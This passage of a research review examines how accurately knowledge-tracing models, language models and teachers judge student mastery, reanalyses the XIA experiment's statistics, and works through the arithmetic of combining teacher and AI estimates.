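Saputra then gave both kinds of model the same 20 previous answers, using new data from 582 test students, and used a logistic model that accounted for the order of those answers. The logistic model now scored 0.1739 and the network 0.1751, so a network's lead can disappear when a logistic model gets the same information. The difference in scores is tiny and comes from a single training run of the network, so it does not show that logistic models are better in general.

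The models' shared limits matter more to a teacher than the difference in their accuracy. In Saputra's first comparison, always predicting the average success rate gave a Brier score of 0.220, and the network reduced that error by less than a fifth. *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms* also reports that models with good overall scores predicted poorly for new students and for wrong answers, the cases where a teacher would most want help.

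Most tests also use students from the same period as the training data. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* that such a test does not measure how well a model will work in a later term or with a later cohort. A teacher who uses the model with next year's class needs it to work for that later cohort.

### How well models predict a later test

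A teacher usually wants to know what a student can do outside the software. Baker, Scruggs and colleagues (2023) tested how well models predict this in *How Well do Contemporary Knowledge Tracing Algorithms Predict the Knowledge Carried out …*. For seven days, 500 American middle-school students played a game about decimals in their mathematics lessons. They then took a test on five skills, such as adding decimals and placing them on a number line. The researchers compared the models' estimates for each skill with the test results.

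They included a very simple baseline, the share of problems the student got right at the first attempt. For some models they used the built-in estimate of the skill, and for others the average of the predicted chances of success, the method that Scruggs, Baker and McLaren had proposed for deep knowledge tracing. These are some of the results, averaged over the five skills:

| Estimate | Correlation with test | RMSE |
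|---|---|---|
| Logistic knowledge tracing, averaged predictions | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Performance factors analysis, built-in estimate | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Share of first attempts correct | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing, averaged predictions | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Deep knowledge tracing, averaged predictions | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing, built-in estimate | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The simple baseline had a higher correlation than four of the six built-in estimates in the study, including the Bayesian knowledge tracing estimate that a dashboard would normally show. Three methods that averaged predictions did clearly better than the baseline, and logistic knowledge tracing did best. It is related to performance factors analysis but more flexible, and the version in this study also accounted for each question's difficulty.

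Performance factors analysis ranked the students well but had the largest errors, because nearly all its final estimates were above 0.99 or below 0.01. A teacher who saw those estimates would have a fair idea of who was ahead but would be far too confident about each student's mastery.

A model that is better at predicting a student's next answer may be no better at predicting a later test score. Khalid and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mao in which Bayesian knowledge tracing predicted test scores better than deep knowledge tracing, although deep knowledge tracing is usually better at predicting the next answer. Both results are several years old, but much of the newer work still evaluates models on how well they predict the next answer.

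Zhang and colleagues compared the Bayesian estimate for 543 students at the end of a lesson in Rori with the students' share of correct answers in the next lesson on the same topic. Students with an estimate below 0.3 got 53% right, and those at 0.98 or above got 83% right. Scores varied little in between, with students between 0.5 and 0.7 getting 63% right and those between 0.8 and 0.9 getting 64%.

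The gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from 30 percentage points to about 7 once the researchers adjusted for differences between students and between problems. Much of the raw gap probably arose because stronger students did better in both lessons. The next lesson taught a different skill, so a small gap does not mean the estimates of the first skill were wrong. But a model's or a teacher's estimates can look accurate because they pick out strong students, even if they measure mastery of a particular skill poorly.

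The choice of model also affects which students reach a cut-off. On the ASSISTments data, Meng and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.80 to each student's record on each skill. Bayesian knowledge tracing passed 89% of the records, after an average of 1.4 answers, while deep knowledge tracing passed 11%. In data from an Australian university course on databases, however, deep knowledge tracing passed every record, while Bayesian knowledge tracing passed 67%.

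Raising the mastery cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 changed students' later accuracy by at most half a percentage point in the Bayesian model. With deep knowledge tracing on the ASSISTments data, later accuracy rose by 13 points, but few records passed the higher cut-off, so the rise may come largely from selecting stronger students. Randomised experiments are better for testing whether a stricter cut-off helps. In one cited by Meng and colleagues, *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, a stricter rule modestly improved students' retention, although the effect varied between students and subjects.

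### Language models as judges

In tests so far, specialised models have predicted students' answers more accurately than general-purpose language models, but the language models tested were weak. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) had several models predict 40 answers for each student from the student's earlier answers. Three specialised models were right 72 to 73% of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.6%, Qwen2.5-7B 64.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%. A baseline that used only the overall percentage of students who answered each question correctly also scored 66.5%.

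The language models had to reply with a single word. They were given the questions and whether each answer was right, but not the student's written working, which a language model can read and a standard mastery model can't. All three are also small and far behind the strongest systems of late 2026. A very small model, Llama-1B, reached 71.0% after extra training on student data, so part of the gap came from a lack of such training.

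*Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the unstable mastery estimates mentioned earlier, compared a language model with deep knowledge tracing. Deep knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.83, and the language model's was 6% lower even after extra training. The language model made larger errors early in a student's record, and its estimates sometimes moved in the wrong direction after an answer. For a teacher who wants to follow a student's progress over several weeks, these reversals matter more than a slightly lower AUC.

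### Comparing teachers with models

The teachers' 0.62 has been corrected for errors in the tests, but the 0.54 of the best model in the decimals study has not, so the two figures don't show that teachers are better. The decimals test had only two to eleven questions per skill, so luck affected the scores. If its reliability was 0.60, the model's corrected correlation would be 0.54 / √0.60, or 0.70. The teachers were also mostly judging general achievement, which is easier, and could draw on months of contact with their students.

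A fair comparison would have teachers and a model judge the same skills of the same students, then score both against a later test. The experiment by Wei and colleagues instead treated the model's estimates as the correct judgments. They checked that these estimates were higher for skills on which students gave more correct answers, which makes the estimates a plausible standard but not one independent of the model.

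*Edustories* (2026) compares education experts and language models directly, but on a different task, predicting whether real classroom cases ended in failure, short-term success or long-term success. The experts were right in 57 to 64% of cases and the language models in 46 to 58%. Kaufmann notes that meta-analyses in other fields tend to find statistical predictions more accurate than human judgment, but neither result shows whether teachers or models judge mastery better.

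The experts and the language models in *Edustories* also made different mistakes. The experts often expected short-term success in cases that failed, while the language models mostly confused short-term with long-term success. These differences matter when teachers combine their own judgment with a model's, because even a less accurate model can help if it is right where the teacher is wrong.

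## Do teachers judge mastery better with AI support than without it?

Teachers may judge mastery better with AI support, but no study has shown this convincingly. The most direct test is the XIA experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which pre-service teachers made smaller errors once they had the full tool. The experiment was too small to show that they improved more than teachers without the tool, and it counted agreement with the tool's own model as accuracy. There is better evidence that teachers judge more accurately when they see a student's recent scores, which requires no AI. An AI estimate is worth having only if it helps teachers more than those scores do.

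### What a plain score does

Oudman, van de Pol and van Gog (2023), in *Effects of cue availability on primary school teachers' accuracy and confidence*, asked 33 Dutch primary teachers to predict how their own students, aged nine and ten, would do on six multiplication problems (such as 6 × 472) and six division problems (such as 282 ÷ 6). The students had worked on a parallel set of problems exactly one week earlier. Each teacher first made predictions for about ten students from their names alone, then uncovered a list of scores from the earlier problems and made predictions for about ten other students. The researchers had chosen the two groups to have similar earlier scores. The analysis covered 553 students.

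| | Multiplication, names only | Multiplication, names and scores | Division, names only | Division, names and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (problems out of 6) | 1.58 | 1.14 | 1.77 | 1.08 |
| Correlation with results | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Confidence (1 to 6) | 4.31 | 4.69 | 4.06 | 4.66 |

Teachers' average error on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 28% for multiplication (from 0.26 to 0.19) and 39% for division (from 0.30 to 0.18) when they could see last week's scores. Their predictions were about right on average even without the scores, so the improvement came from better distinguishing stronger students from weaker ones, as the higher correlations show.

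The teachers predicted performance on six problems, which is not quite the same as judging mastery. One strength, which many other reference standards lack, is that the predictions were compared with new answers that the students were writing while their teachers made the predictions. Following the list could therefore help only as far as last week's scores predicted this week's. One weakness is that every teacher made the names-only predictions first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The effect of practice was probably small, because the teachers saw no results before making the other predictions.

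Without the scores, the teachers relied mostly on their view of each student's general ability in mathematics. That view correlated about 0.8 with their predictions but only 0.38 with the actual results in multiplication and 0.50 in division. When the teachers had the scores, their predictions followed them closely, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.94.

It is fair to ask what the teachers then added to the list, and a rough calculation suggests very little. Suppose last week's scores had the same average and spread as this week's. Somebody who simply copied them would have this error:

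RMSE of copying = SD × √(2 × (1 − r))

Here SD is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the correlation between the two weeks. For multiplication, copying gives an RMSE of 2.11 × √(2 × 0.33) = 1.71 problems, compared with about 1.68 for the teachers. For division, copying gives 1.60, compared with about 1.59 for the teachers.

The teachers could have done better than copying last week's scores by allowing for luck. A student who got all six multiplication problems right last week would get, on average, about 5.3 right this week, because some of the perfect scores were lucky. Pulling every score toward the average would have lowered the RMSE to about 1.57 for multiplication and 1.51 for division. The teachers' knowledge of their students would have helped less. When Oudman and colleagues added the teachers' ratings of effort, interest, self-confidence and similar traits to last week's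 scores, the share of variation they could explain in this week's scores rose from 48% to 53% for multiplication and from 64% to 65% for division.

Teachers were more confident when they had the scores, and on average their added confidence was justified. They also need to know which of their judgments are unreliable so they can check them before acting. In division, the correlation between a teacher's confidence and the size of the error strengthened from −0.21 to −0.38, so teachers were better at sensing which predictions were wrong. In multiplication, the correlation stayed at −0.17. A more detailed analysis found a small improvement in multiplication, but only when the researchers excluded outliers.

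Information about performance does not always help this much. Oudman and colleagues describe their own 2018 experiment, in which teachers judged how well students understood decimals. Teachers who saw students' names and written answers were no more accurate than teachers who saw only the names. Those who saw the answers had to work out for themselves what the answers showed about students' understanding, and kept using their general impressions of the students. In the later experiment, somebody had already counted the correct answers on problems almost identical to the ones the teachers were judging.

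A mastery estimate also saves the teacher the work of interpreting answers, so it could help for the same reason. But a plain score saves that work too. In the decimals study by Baker and colleagues, one such score, the share of problems students got right on the first attempt, predicted results on a later test better than the built-in estimate from Bayesian knowledge tracing did. A teacher who followed that estimate as closely as the Dutch teachers followed their list might have been better off with the plain score.

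### How the XIA experiment worked

Wei and colleagues recruited 21 pre-service teachers of mathematics and technology in China who were close to graduating and had completed about half a year of classroom placement. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of seven. One group had no tool, one had XIA's statistics screens, and one had full support, which added NeuralCD's diagnosis and explanations to those screens.

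The experiment took place in one online session. In the pre-test, all the teachers judged two students' mastery from the students' answers to high-school mathematics questions, without any tool. All three groups then received the same short lesson on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from answers while accounting for question difficulty. Next, the experimenter demonstrated the complete version of XIA to every group, including the one that would have no tool. The demonstration showed diagnoses of the two pre-test students, and the teachers could explore XIA and ask questions. In the post-test, the teachers judged new students on different questions about the same knowledge components.

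The material covered only four students and five knowledge components, and two of the students belonged to the pre-test. If each teacher judged all five components for the other two students, each teacher's post-test score is based on ten judgments.

Wei and colleagues don't explicitly say that the tool was open during the post-test, but it almost certainly was. All the groups had the same lesson and explored the same full version, so their support could have differed only in what they could access during the post-test. A teacher in the full-support group could read NeuralCD's estimate for the student they were judging, so a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean the teacher had become a better judge.

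Because of the shared demonstration, even the teachers in the no-tool group had studied the model's diagnoses of two students and could compare them with their own earlier judgments. If they learned something from this, the experiment understates the benefit of the tool over ordinary practice. However, because all the teachers had the demonstration, a difference between the groups in the post-test could not come from the lesson or from extra attention by the experimenter.

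The statistics screens also included some mastery figures, such as a chart of a student's mastery across knowledge components, so no group saw a mastery estimate alone or statistics without mastery figures. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an estimate alone, such as "Factoring quadratics: 0.80", would affect a teacher's judgment.

### What happened to the errors

The table shows each group's average errors on the 0-to-1 scale. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if only chance were at work. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

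| Group | MAE before | MAE after | Change | p | RMSE before | RMSE after | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.148 | 0.135 | −9% | 0.55 | 0.180 | 0.159 | −12% | 0.33 |
| Statistics | 0.176 | 0.143 | −19% | 0.45 | 0.204 | 0.170 | −17% | 0.47 |
| Full support | 0.165 | 0.102 | −38% | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.124 | −35% | 0.02 |

Errors fell in all three groups, and fell most with full support. Only the full-support group's improvement was significant, and the differences in improvement between groups were not. The study therefore does not show that the tool helped, because one group's change can be significant and another's non-significant even when the two groups hardly differ.

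The most important comparison is between full support and no tool. Mean absolute error fell by 0.063 with full support and by 0.013 with no tool, a difference of 0.050. Wei and colleagues report a p-value of 0.46 for the difference, but their own figures suggest it should be much lower.

The check takes three steps. A t-value is a change divided by its standard error, which measures how much the change would vary by chance from one sample of teachers to another. Dividing each group's change by its t-value therefore gives back the standard error:

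- full support: 0.063 / 3.78 = 0.017
- no tool: 0.013 / 0.64 = 0.020

The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.017² + 0.020²) = 0.026, so the t-value is 0.050 / 0.026, or about 1.9, but the published value is 0.77. For full support versus statistics, the same calculation gives about 0.7, but the published value is 1.75. The two rows appear to be swapped in the table. The values for RMSE also suggest a swap, since the recalculation gives 1.5 and 0.7 where the table has 1.03 and 1.64. The values don't match exactly even after swapping the rows, so there may be another error.

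The correction makes the result more favorable to XIA, but still not statistically significant (t = 1.9, p of about 0.08). The 95% confidence interval for the tool's advantage runs from about −0.01 to 0.11, so the data are almost as consistent with a tool that removes most of a teacher's error as with one that has no effect.

Part of the 0.050 difference in improvement also comes from where the groups started. On the pre-test, the no-tool group happened to have the smaller error, 0.148 against 0.165 for the full-support group. On the post-test, the full-support group's error was lower by 0.033, so about a third of the difference in improvement reflects the pre-test gap. Groups that start with larger errors by chance tend to improve more the next time, even if nothing has helped them.

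### How large an effect could seven teachers per group reveal?

A non-significant result from an experiment this small is weak evidence that the tool does not work. With seven teachers in each group and this much variation in how teachers changed, the experiment had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between full support and no tool only if full support reduced average error by at least about 0.08 more than practice alone. That is about half of the 0.165 average error that the full-support teachers started with.

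If the true advantage is the 0.050 that the researchers observed, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 17 teachers per group. If the true advantage is half as large, which would still be useful to a school, reaching 80% would take a little over 60 per group.

The experiment was even less likely to show what the diagnosis and explanations add to the statistics, because improvement varied widely among teachers in the statistics group. The true difference would have had to be about 0.14, most of these teachers' initial error, for the experiment to be likely to detect it.

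Adding more teachers would not be enough, because they would all still be judging the same few students. If one of the two post-test students had made several careless slips, and NeuralCD happened to account for them well, the full-support group's judgments would appear accurate however many teachers took part. The result might be quite different with two other students. To draw conclusions about students in general, an experiment needs a large sample of students as well as of teachers.

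### Did the teachers become more accurate, or only closer to the model?

The reference standard raises a more serious doubt than the size of the groups, because it came from NeuralCD, the same model that produces XIA's diagnoses. Wei and colleagues created the standard by fitting NeuralCD to 3,318 answers from a Chinese high school, with about 25 questions per student for each knowledge component. XIA's diagnoses used only the answers in the test.

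Practice may have reduced the no-tool group's error by 0.013. If it did the same for the full-support group, the remaining fall in that group's error is from 0.152 to 0.102, or about a third. If the advice had matched the reference standard exactly, teachers would have produced that fall by moving a third of the way from their own judgment toward the advice, whether or not NeuralCD was right about the students. The advice used fewer answers than the reference standard and would have differed from it somewhat, so the teachers probably moved more than a third of the way.

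The result is still of some use to a school that already trusts NeuralCD's estimates from a long record. The school could conclude that XIA brings teachers closer to those estimates when only a short record is available. To begin to check whether the teachers judged the students better, the researchers could use their existing data to rescore the judgments against each student's share of correct answers on questions outside the test.

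The paper also reports no score for the AI alone, so readers can't tell whether the teachers improved on its estimates. The teachers with full support had an MAE of 0.102 against the reference standard. If NeuralCD's estimates from the test answers had an MAE of 0.05, the teachers made them worse, and a school would have come closer to the reference standard by using the model's estimates unchanged. If the model's MAE was 0.15, the teachers corrected many of its errors.

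### Did the tool prevent the worst errors?

Wei and colleagues argue that XIA was especially good at preventing severe misjudgments, because the full-support group's RMSE, which gives large errors extra weight, fell by more than its MAE (0.067 against 0.063). But RMSE also started higher, at 0.190 against 0.165, and fell by less in relative terms, 35% against 38%.

Large errors shrank, but no faster than ordinary ones. The ratio of RMSE to MAE rose slightly, from 1.15 to 1.22, and it would have fallen if extreme errors had shrunk the most. The pattern is roughly what would happen if the teachers simply moved toward the model's estimates. A teacher who always moves a third of the way reduces every gap by a third, so MAE and RMSE fall by the same percentage.

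The researchers also note that the spread of scores within the full-support group narrowed. That spread measures how much the teachers' average errors differ from one another. Narrowing is expected when seven people consult the same numbers, and it provides little evidence about whether any one teacher still badly misjudges a student.

Teachers can feel that they are thinking harder about assessment without judging measurably better, so their own accounts of their progress can't replace accuracy scores. On a seven-point scale of reflection, the full-support group's answers rose by 0.86 points and the no-tool group's by 0.04, a clearly significant difference. The statistics group's answers rose by 0.70 points, nearly as much as the full-support group's, but its accuracy showed no reliable improvement.

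Wei and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that their design does not separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of practice, instruction and exposure to the tool. They also suggest that accuracy develops slowly and that a single session is too short to change it much. That may be true of a teacher's unaided skill, but it is less convincing for teachers who have the tool open, since reading an estimate off a screen doesn't require long training.

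Full support reduced the MAE by 38%, which is comparable to the 28% and 39% reductions that the Dutch teachers achieved with a list of last week's scores. The comparison is loose, because the Dutch teachers began with only names, while the Chinese pre-service teachers already had the students' answers in the pre-test, which left the AI tool less room to improve their judgments. But the Dutch teachers had to predict new answers, while XIA's users only had to come closer to a model like the one advising them.

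### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Other recent experiments with educators involve related tasks or lack a group working without AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review, found very few studies of teachers. It also found that much of the research on AI in education looks at short-term results under restricted conditions, such as a single 20-minute experiment.

The most informative comparison is in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), though its participants evaluated tutors, not students. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment platform decided whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. To count as effective, praise had to be specific and credit effort more than talent, so "good job" would not qualify. Each participant judged 20 pieces of praise without AI and 20 in each of four conditions that included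 a verdict from GPT-4. Three of those four conditions also included some form of explanation.

This design avoids two of the problems with the XIA experiment. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist decided which praise was effective, so agreeing with the AI did not automatically count as being right. The researchers also fixed the AI's accuracy by selecting cases so that it was correct on 16 of every 20. The table averages the four AI conditions.

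| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tutors | 69.6% | 71.6% | 80% |
| Online participants | 71.4% | 75.5% | 80% |

AI support raised accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. The task was also hard for people without AI support. Participants could have scored 65% by approving everything, since 13 of every 20 pieces of praise were effective. The tutors started 10 percentage points behind the AI and gained 2 points with its support. The online participants started about 9 points behind and gained 4. The difference between these gains may be due to chance, since the statistical test did not show that the two groups benefited to different degrees.

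Participants judged more accurately with GPT-4's verdicts than without them, but 4 to 8 points less accurately than GPT-4 alone. The XIA experiment reports only how people did with and without AI support. If teachers treated mastery estimates as these participants treated GPT-4's verdicts, they would judge somewhat better than before but still worse than the estimates themselves. It is uncertain whether teachers would treat them the same way, because a teacher who sees an estimate of 0.80 can settle on a number between it and their own, whereas a yes-or-no verdict allows no such compromise.

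*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying mastery judgments in one respect, because its 59 pre-service teachers made numerical predictions about students. They predicted the final grades of 25 students from eight facts about each, such as study time, absences and grades from the first two terms. Half of the teachers saw the AI's prediction before making their own. The other half predicted first, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their answer. The average error did not differ significantly between the groups. Because both groups saw the AI's prediction, comparing them can't show whether AI support was better than none.

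The same experiment found smaller errors when teacher and AI agreed, but this does not show that AI support improved teachers' judgments. A student with the same grade in both earlier terms is easy to predict, so the teacher and the AI will tend to agree about that student and both be nearly right, even if the teacher has never seen the AI's prediction.

Some systems now try to assess much more than whether answers are right or wrong. *OpenCD* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that analyses how young children represent numbers by moving objects, drawing, writing and speaking. One first-grader, asked to show 46, dragged two squares onto the screen and wrote 20 for each, then added three circles and wrote 2 for each. She explained that each block has a number inside. Marking her answer only as right or wrong would leave out most of what a teacher could learn from it about her understanding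 of place value.

Two expert teachers reviewed the system's diagnoses of 16 first-graders and rated 90.3% of the diagnoses "completely reasonable". This is an easier test than independent agreement, because an expert can find a diagnosis reasonable without having reached it on their own. Zheng and colleagues then had 20 primary teachers try the system. In surveys and interviews, the teachers reported less work and more insight into children's thinking. Those are good reasons to want such a tool, but they don't show that the teachers' judgments became more accurate, and the XIA questionnaires give us reason not to assume that they did.

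The registration of *Teacher Biases and AI* describes a larger test of AI support for grading. Each teacher grades one piece of real, handwritten student work. A third of the teachers have no AI, a third have an ordinary chatbot, and a third have an AI assistant trained for the task. The researchers also randomly vary the name on the work to check whether AI support changes how teachers treat students from different backgrounds. Grading is a narrower task than judging mastery, because the teacher only has to assess the answers on the page, not infer what the student would do with another question.

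## When can advice improve a judgment, and when does it make it worse?

Advice usually improves a person's judgment if the adviser is at least as accurate as that person and makes different mistakes. It makes the judgment worse if the person gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Both can happen to a teacher in one class, because a model that is accurate about most students can be badly wrong about a few.

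### The arithmetic of combining two judgments

Suppose a teacher makes an estimate, sees the model's estimate, and settles on a number in between:

final judgment = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

The weight on advice, w, is 0 for a teacher who ignores the advice and 1 for a teacher who adopts it. Subtracting the student's true mastery from each estimate shows that the errors combine in the same way:

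final error = (1 − w) × teacher's error + w × AI's error

Assume that neither the teacher nor the AI is biased, so each one's errors average zero. Let T be the teacher's typical error, measured as RMSE, let A be the AI's, and let r be the correlation between the two. The correlation is positive when teacher and AI tend to overestimate the same students and underestimate the same students. Squaring the final error and averaging over students gives

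mean squared error = (1 − w)²T² + w²A² + 2w(1 − w)rTA

Advice helps if this is smaller than T², the teacher's mean squared error without advice. Subtracting T² from both sides, dividing by w and rearranging gives the condition

w < 2(T² − rTA) / (T² + A² − 2rTA)

The best weight is half of this limit, as long as that half lies between 0 and 1. If the AI is as accurate as the teacher, the limit is 1, so moving any part of the way toward the advice improves the judgment unless their errors are perfectly correlated. The limit falls as the AI gets worse. Once r reaches T/A, even a small move toward the advice makes the judgment worse.

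Complementarity is harder to achieve. It means that the person with AI advice is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Some weight between 0 and 1 will achieve it only if

r < smaller typical error / larger typical error

This condition makes complementarity possible, but the teacher must still give the advice a suitable weight and cannot check at the time whether that weighting has worked. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that researchers can establish complementarity only afterwards, when they have the right answers.

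As with a panel of experts, averaging does nothing about a bias that teacher and AI share.

### Ordinary and unusual students

Take a teacher with a typical error of 0.20 for every student. For ordinary students the AI's typical error is 0.10, but for unusual students it is 0.40. The correlation between the errors is 0.3 in both groups, and one student in ten is unusual. These values are for illustration. If the teacher always moves halfway toward the advice, the mean squared errors are

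- ordinary students: 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.0155, an RMSE of 0.12
- unusual students: 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.024 = 0.062, an RMSE of 0.25

The table compares this with other ways of using the advice.

| RMSE | Ordinary students | Unusual students | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Teacher moves a fifth of the way (w = 0.20) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
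| Teacher moves halfway (w = 0.50) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Teacher moves about two thirds of the way (w = 0.65) | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| AI for ordinary students, teacher for unusual ones | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

For ordinary students, any weight on the advice helps, since the weight below which advice improves the judgment is above 1. A teacher who moves halfway toward the AI's estimate reduces their error from 0.20 to 0.12, but copying the AI would reduce it to 0.10. Complementarity, where the combined judgment is better than either the teacher's or the AI's alone, is possible because the correlation between their errors (0.3) is less than the ratio of the AI's error to the teacher's (0.10/0.20). However, the teacher must move more than 79% of the way to achieve it, and even the best weight, 0.89, only reduces the error to 0.098.

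For unusual students, the limit is 0.21. A teacher who moves halfway goes well past it, and the error rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

The halfway teacher's average error over the whole class falls to 0.14, which is lower than the error of either the teacher or the AI alone. In an experiment that reported only this average, the result would count as complementarity, even though the teacher now judges unusual students less accurately than before. The average error would rise above the teacher's own only if unusual students made up more than half the class.

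The same conflict appears in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022). In one of its examples, doctors grade the severity of a disease with an average error of 0.75 grades, compared with 0.50 for an algorithm and 0.45 for doctors using the algorithm. But for the half of the patients whom doctors already judged well, using the algorithm raises the average error from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever a combination of human and algorithm beats both overall, it must do worse than the unaided human on at least one type of case.

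The proof assumes that, for each type of case, the combined error lies between the human's and the algorithm's. Averaging two estimates can break this assumption, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the teacher and the AI both had a typical error of 0.20 for every student, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, averaging their estimates would reduce the typical error to 0.16 for every group of students. So advice may make judgments of some students worse when the AI's accuracy varies a lot, but this isn't inevitable.

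No single weight works well for every student. A weight of 0.65 minimises the error for the whole class but is worse for the unusual students than moving halfway towards the advice. A weight of 0.20 protects those students but loses much of the benefit for everyone else. If a teacher could tell which students were unusual and ignored the advice only for them, the overall error would fall to 0.11.

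### Why a model misjudges some students

A student who is ordinary in class can still be an unusual case for a model, most simply because the model has few of the student's answers. In the knowledge-tracing example, one right answer raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.79, and one wrong answer lowers it to 0.22. So a lucky guess or careless slip can largely determine the estimate for a student who has just joined the class.

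Guessing causes errors when it succeeds more often than the model assumes. The model assumes that a student without the skill will guess correctly one time in five, but on true-or-false questions the student will do so half the time. That student will get two in a row right one time in four, which is enough to pass the 0.95 threshold.

Copied work is more certain to have the same effect. If a student copies three correct answers from a friend, the estimate is 0.99. Tagging a question with the wrong skill, as in the earlier Q-matrix examples, can make the estimate too high or too low.

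More answers of the same kind solve only the first of these problems. If the student keeps copying, or the questions stay mistagged, a longer record moves the estimate further toward the wrong value.

A teacher may have information that the model can't access, such as that two students handed in identical homework, or that a student's written working shows correct factoring. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema as usual although he has just broken his leg. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows that complementarity in yes-or-no decisions depends on the human and the AI correcting each other's errors.

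When a teacher overrules the model on whether a student has passed a mastery cut-off, either a wrong decision becomes right or a right one becomes wrong. The teacher improves on the model only if more than half of these changes are correct. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a strong advantage for the AI can lead people to correct it less, which removes the corrections that could make the combination better than the AI alone.

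### When teacher and model read the same answers

When a teacher and a model rely on the same student answers, they share some errors. For example, if a student picks the right fraction by luck, both will tend to overestimate the student's mastery.

In the extreme case, the teacher has only the information the model uses and interprets it less consistently. The teacher's error then equals the model's error plus an unrelated error of the teacher's own. The average product of the two errors is A², so their correlation is A²/(TA), or A/T, which is the point at which complementarity becomes impossible. With T = 0.20 and A = 0.10, the correlation is 0.5 and the best weight on advice is 1, so the teacher can do no better than copy the model.

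A teacher can improve on the AI's estimate only by knowing something the AI doesn't or by interpreting the student's answers better. Even then, the gain is limited if the AI is much more accurate than the teacher. In this example, if their errors were completely uncorrelated, the best combination of their judgments would have an error of 0.089, compared with 0.10 for the AI alone. If the teacher and the AI each had an error of 0.10, and those errors were uncorrelated, averaging their judgments would reduce the error to 0.071.

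Teachers in the XIA experiment had little chance to use private knowledge, because they had never met the students and saw the same answers as the model. They would have more to contribute about their own students, but their general impressions might not help much. In the Dutch experiment, such impressions added little to last week's scores. Knowing that a student copied a particular answer could be far more useful, but only for the few students it concerns.

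Combining two judgments can improve accuracy more when their errors differ. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and neural networks classify 4,800 noisy photographs. The correlation between underlying confidence scores was about 0.7 for two people, but about 0.4 for a person and a network. A statistical model that combined one person's judgments with one network's was often more accurate than the same model combining two people's or two networks'. With a weak network, however, the pair did not always beat two people, so different errors did not always make up for a large gap in ability.

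Simulations in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) show a similar pattern for shared information. As the human and the model used more of the same features, combining their judgments on each case helped less, and assigning each case to whichever was better at it helped more.

When a teacher and a model use the same evidence, a teacher who treats their agreement as confirmation can also become overconfident. Suppose a teacher starts from a 40% chance of mastery and sees one correct answer. Ignoring any learning during the question, the answer should raise the teacher's estimate to 75%, which is also the model's estimate. If the teacher then treats the model's estimate as a second piece of evidence, the same answer counts twice and the judgment rises to 93%. Averaging the two estimates would have left it at 75%.

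*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) identifies when this double counting does harm. If the person and the AI share little information, the person benefits from the advice even when ignoring the overlap. With moderate overlap, weak advice makes the person less accurate and is better withheld. Only a sufficiently capable AI makes up for the double counting.

Teachers can avoid the mistake only if they know what information the model uses. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) notes that decision-makers in many settings don't clearly understand this. A teacher who doesn't know whether an estimate includes last night's homework can't tell whether to adjust the estimate for it.

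### What experiments in other fields have found

Across many tasks, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the better of person and AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, with positive values in favor of the combination:

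| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows suggest that combining a person with an AI works better when the person is the stronger of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this may be because people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. In one study they cite, an AI identified birds correctly 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored only 55% alone and 69% with the AI.

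We don't know which of these cases fits judgments of student mastery, but the results for people who judged praise with GPT-4's help resemble those for the hotel reviews.

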